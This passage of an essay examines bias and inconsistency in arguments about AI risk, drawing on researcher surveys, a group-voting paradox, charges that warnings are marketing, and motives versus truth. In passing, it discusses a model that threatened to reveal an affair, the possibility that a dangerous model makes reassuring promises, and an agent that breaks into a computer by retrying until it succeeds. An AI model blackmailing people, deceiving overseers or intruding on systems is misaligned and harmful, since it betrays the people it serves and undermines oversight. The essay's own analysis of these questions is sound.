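Industry respondents agreed most that AIs will be tools and that people overstate the risks, as one would expect if their interests influenced them. But the samples are tiny. The published averages fit groups of about 14 people in industry, 55 academics and 7 safety researchers. With a standard deviation of 1.19 for the "overstated" question, the standard error of the difference between industry and academics is roughly

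1.19 × √(1/14 + 1/55) ≈ 0.36

The difference is only 0.30, so it could easily be chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between industry and safety researchers, which is 2.00 with a standard error of about 0.55. Selection is a better explanation, since most of the safety researchers came from the same Cambridge programme, which also funded the survey, and people often go into safety research because they already believe the risk is serious.

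Some of the industry respondents' answers do not suit a sales pitch. This group was the least likely to think that existing methods can produce AGI, and the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

Besides interest and informed disagreement, Field offers a third explanation, that many sceptics have never encountered the argument they reject. In the survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea behind the power-seeking argument. Of those who knew the idea well, 29% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. This only weakly supports Field's explanation, because reading the argument may change people's minds, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read it. Reading a short passage about AI risk during the survey barely changed respondents' opinions.

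For a newer survey, *Research Community Perspectives on “Intelligence” and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues questioned 303 researchers from several fields. The respondents agreed most on generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as the marks of intelligence, but only 29% considered current systems intelligent. About 16% said that developing intelligent systems was a goal of their research, and they were more likely than the others to call current systems intelligent. Their hopes may have influenced their judgement, or they may have chosen the goal because they already thought it achievable. The survey was too early to reflect the mathematical results of 2026.

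### How a group can contradict itself when no member does

Suppose that three directors of an AI company vote on three statements.

| | Our models understand | If they understand, they need outside controls | They need outside controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each director's answers are consistent. Director B thinks a model can understand and still be harmless, and director C thinks the models don't understand. Yet the majority answers are inconsistent: the models understand, understanding calls for controls, and no controls are necessary.

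The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a procedure accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, treats all members alike, and decides every statement by the same rule, based only on the votes on that statement. When the statements are logically connected, as they are here, no such procedure can guarantee that the group's judgements will be both complete and consistent.

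A group can avoid contradicting itself by giving up one of these conditions. For example, the directors could vote only on the first two statements and accept whatever follows. The company would then support outside controls, although two of its three directors oppose them. A company's board can impose a rule like this, so it is fair to expect the company's public statements to be consistent. An industry has no such body. If one firm's founder says that models understand and another's says that they only guess words, the two founders disagree, but the industry has not contradicted itself in the way a company could.

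A company can also contradict itself without holding a vote, by choosing different speakers for different audiences. It might send an enthusiastic engineer to a product launch and a sceptical colleague to a parliamentary hearing. Both would say what they believe, and the company would still benefit from the contradiction. Meta's statements about Llama 2 would fit this pattern, although there's no evidence that Meta chose Clegg and the researchers for that reason.

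Contradictory arguments are also common in the dispute over climate regulation. In a 2016 paper, the psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and John Cook and the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd collected arguments against climate science. Some people say that the world is cooling, others that the warming is natural, and others that it is good for us. Lewandowsky, Cook and Lloyd argued that people who reject climate science attack each inconvenient finding as it comes up, without checking whether their objections fit together. The objections agree only that something must be wrong with the evidence for cutting emissions.

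The selective position on AI similarly combines two conflicting claims, "it understands" and "it only guesses words", that both help someone who wants people to buy the product and governments not to regulate it. The comparison is limited, because climate science is well established while experts disagree widely about catastrophic AI risk, so rejecting the warnings is not in itself a sign of bad reasoning. And when the conflicting arguments come from different people, as with the three directors, the conflict is not evidence of how any one of them thinks.

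Listeners may do little to discourage contradictions. Research on everyday arguments found that people's judgments of an argument depend more on their prior beliefs than on its quality, so a speaker whose audience already agrees may never hear an objection. The title of a related paper by Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, suggests that people forgive inconsistency more readily than some other faults.

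### The charge that warnings are advertising

People who warn of catastrophe also have interests. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both just filed preliminary papers to sell shares to the public, drew attention to the prospect of AI systems that design their successors with little human help. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* reported the reactions. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulations that would sideline its competitors. Marcus said the two companies' talk of slowing down "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to soothe a public that had turned against AI.

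The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *AI's False Gods* (2025) that talk of existential risk makes flawed systems look all-powerful, which attracts users and investors and encourages an arms race with China. On this view, the people most vocal about the danger have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

A company that calls its models powerful both when it sells them and when it warns about them credits them with the same abilities each time. The charge is that it has a bad reason for calling them powerful, not that it adopts a view of them selectively.

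The charge that companies warn of AI risk to advertise themselves has some force, since saying that a company may soon build something more capable than any human could also attract investors. But the argument that AI may seek power is older than the companies' products, and Altman wrote about the danger years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Advertising could still explain how often companies repeat the argument, and when.

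The companies' own proposals do not show whether their warnings are sincere. Anthropic suggested a worldwide system for suspending the most advanced AI development, but only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead. According to The Star, people widely regard that condition as almost impossible to meet soon. A company that wanted only publicity would like such a proposal, because it would probably never have to stop. But a company that was sincerely afraid might propose the same thing, because stopping alone would let rivals it trusted less take the lead. A company would give better evidence of sincerity by making a sacrifice that its rivals did not, such as holding back a profitable model.

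AI Now may be right that warnings help the industry grow, although it seems hard to compare their effect with that of the products themselves. If warnings do have this effect, people who are worried should word them differently, but that wouldn't mean they are wrong about the danger.

### Citing successes and passing over failures

Summerfield and colleagues accused researchers who study AI scheming of relying on striking anecdotes. People who warn of catastrophe can easily collect a model's most alarming successes and leave out its failures. The safety researchers in Field's survey were much more inclined than the others to believe that existing methods can produce AGI. People with that belief will tend to trust impressive results and doubt disappointing ones, by the same arithmetic as in the death penalty example.

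The best reply is that one success shows that a system can do something, however often it has failed, and an attacker may need only one. Suppose that an agent breaks into a well-defended computer in 2% of its attempts, and that the attempts are independent. If nobody notices its failures and it can try 200 times, the probability that it gets in at least once is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

If the defenders shut it out after ten attempts, the probability is

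1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

A report of a single break-in is a fair answer to someone who says the agent could never break in. To estimate the danger, readers also need the failure rate and the number of attempts the defenders would allow. Someone who reports only the success omits both, and a critic who reports only that the agent failed 98 times in 100 omits the number of attempts.

People who warn of catastrophe can also use the parrot claim selectively. They might treat a model's threat to reveal an affair as evidence of what the model is trying to do, but dismiss the same model's promise never to harm anyone as an imitation of its training data. That would be the selective position in reverse, because they would count the model's words as evidence only when the words are frightening.

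People who warn of risk can partly defend giving a model's threat more weight than its promise. A model with dangerous goals would have a reason to make reassuring promises, so a promise is weak evidence of safety, but a model with harmless goals has no similar reason to blackmail people. This defence fails if the model is only playing a role, because it might then produce either the threat or the promise. Researchers who want to use the threat as evidence therefore have to test for role-play, as Anthropic tried to do with its control runs, and they should apply the same test to the promise.

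### Bad products that take people's jobs

Some critics of the industry also seem inconsistent about what AI can do. They call it useless when companies try to sell it, then warn that it will take people's jobs. *AI's False Gods* refers to "the shallowness of today's AI models" but also says that current AI has profound effects on the public. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told reporters that the real danger is already here, in job losses, wider surveillance and growing concentrations of power.

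These statements are compatible, because a product can be poor and still change people's lives if someone powerful decides to use it. Suppose an employee costs a firm $100 a day and does work worth $150, while a program costs $10 and does work worth $80. The firm gains $50 a day from the employee and $70 from the program, so it replaces the employee. The poor quality is part of the harm, because customers now get work worth little more than half as much. Similarly, a face recognition system that the police act on is more dangerous if it often picks out the wrong person.

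The reply does not cover the claim that AI is worthless. If the program did no useful work, the firm would lose $10 a day on it and would do better to keep the employee. Managers who believed the advertising might replace people anyway, but the losses would eventually show up in the accounts and many firms would hire people again. A critic can therefore consistently say that AI is bad at a job and will take it over, but would struggle to explain how useless software could replace workers permanently.

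AI Now and Whittaker do not make that mistake, because neither of them calls AI worthless in these remarks.

### Why a motive does not refute an argument

Huang said that people who issue dire warnings must have ulterior reasons, and critics say the same of Huang, whose company sells AI chips. Both sides may be right about each other's motives, but that would not show that either is wrong about AI. The sociologist Robert Merton described a norm of science he called universalism, under which scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, regardless of who makes it. MacCoun (1998) notes that the public widely shares Merton's norms, which helps explain why an accusation of bias sounds so damaging.

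A motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false, and almost every claim about AI comes from someone with a motive. Chipmakers and laboratories profit from growth, LeCun's company benefits if language models reach their limits, and campaigners gain donations and influence when people are afraid. Some of these people say that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and others say that it is not. One of those claims must be true, even though people with something to gain make both.

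A motive does matter when listeners have to take someone's word. Suppose an executive says that an unreleased model is safe. Because the executive wants to sell it, they would say this with a probability of 0.95 if the model were safe and 0.90 if it were not. A listener who started out at 50% should then put the probability that it is safe at

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The executive's assurance provides almost no evidence that the model is safe, but neither the assurance nor the motive behind it is evidence that the model is unsafe.

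The same applies to a laboratory that says its unreleased model is frighteningly capable, if it would probably have said so anyway to impress investors. In both cases, letting outsiders test the model can do more for the company's credibility than insisting that it means well. Knowing the company's motive helps the outsiders decide what to check first, such as whether a company offering reassurance left out failed safety tests, or whether one issuing a warning left out runs in which nothing alarming happened.
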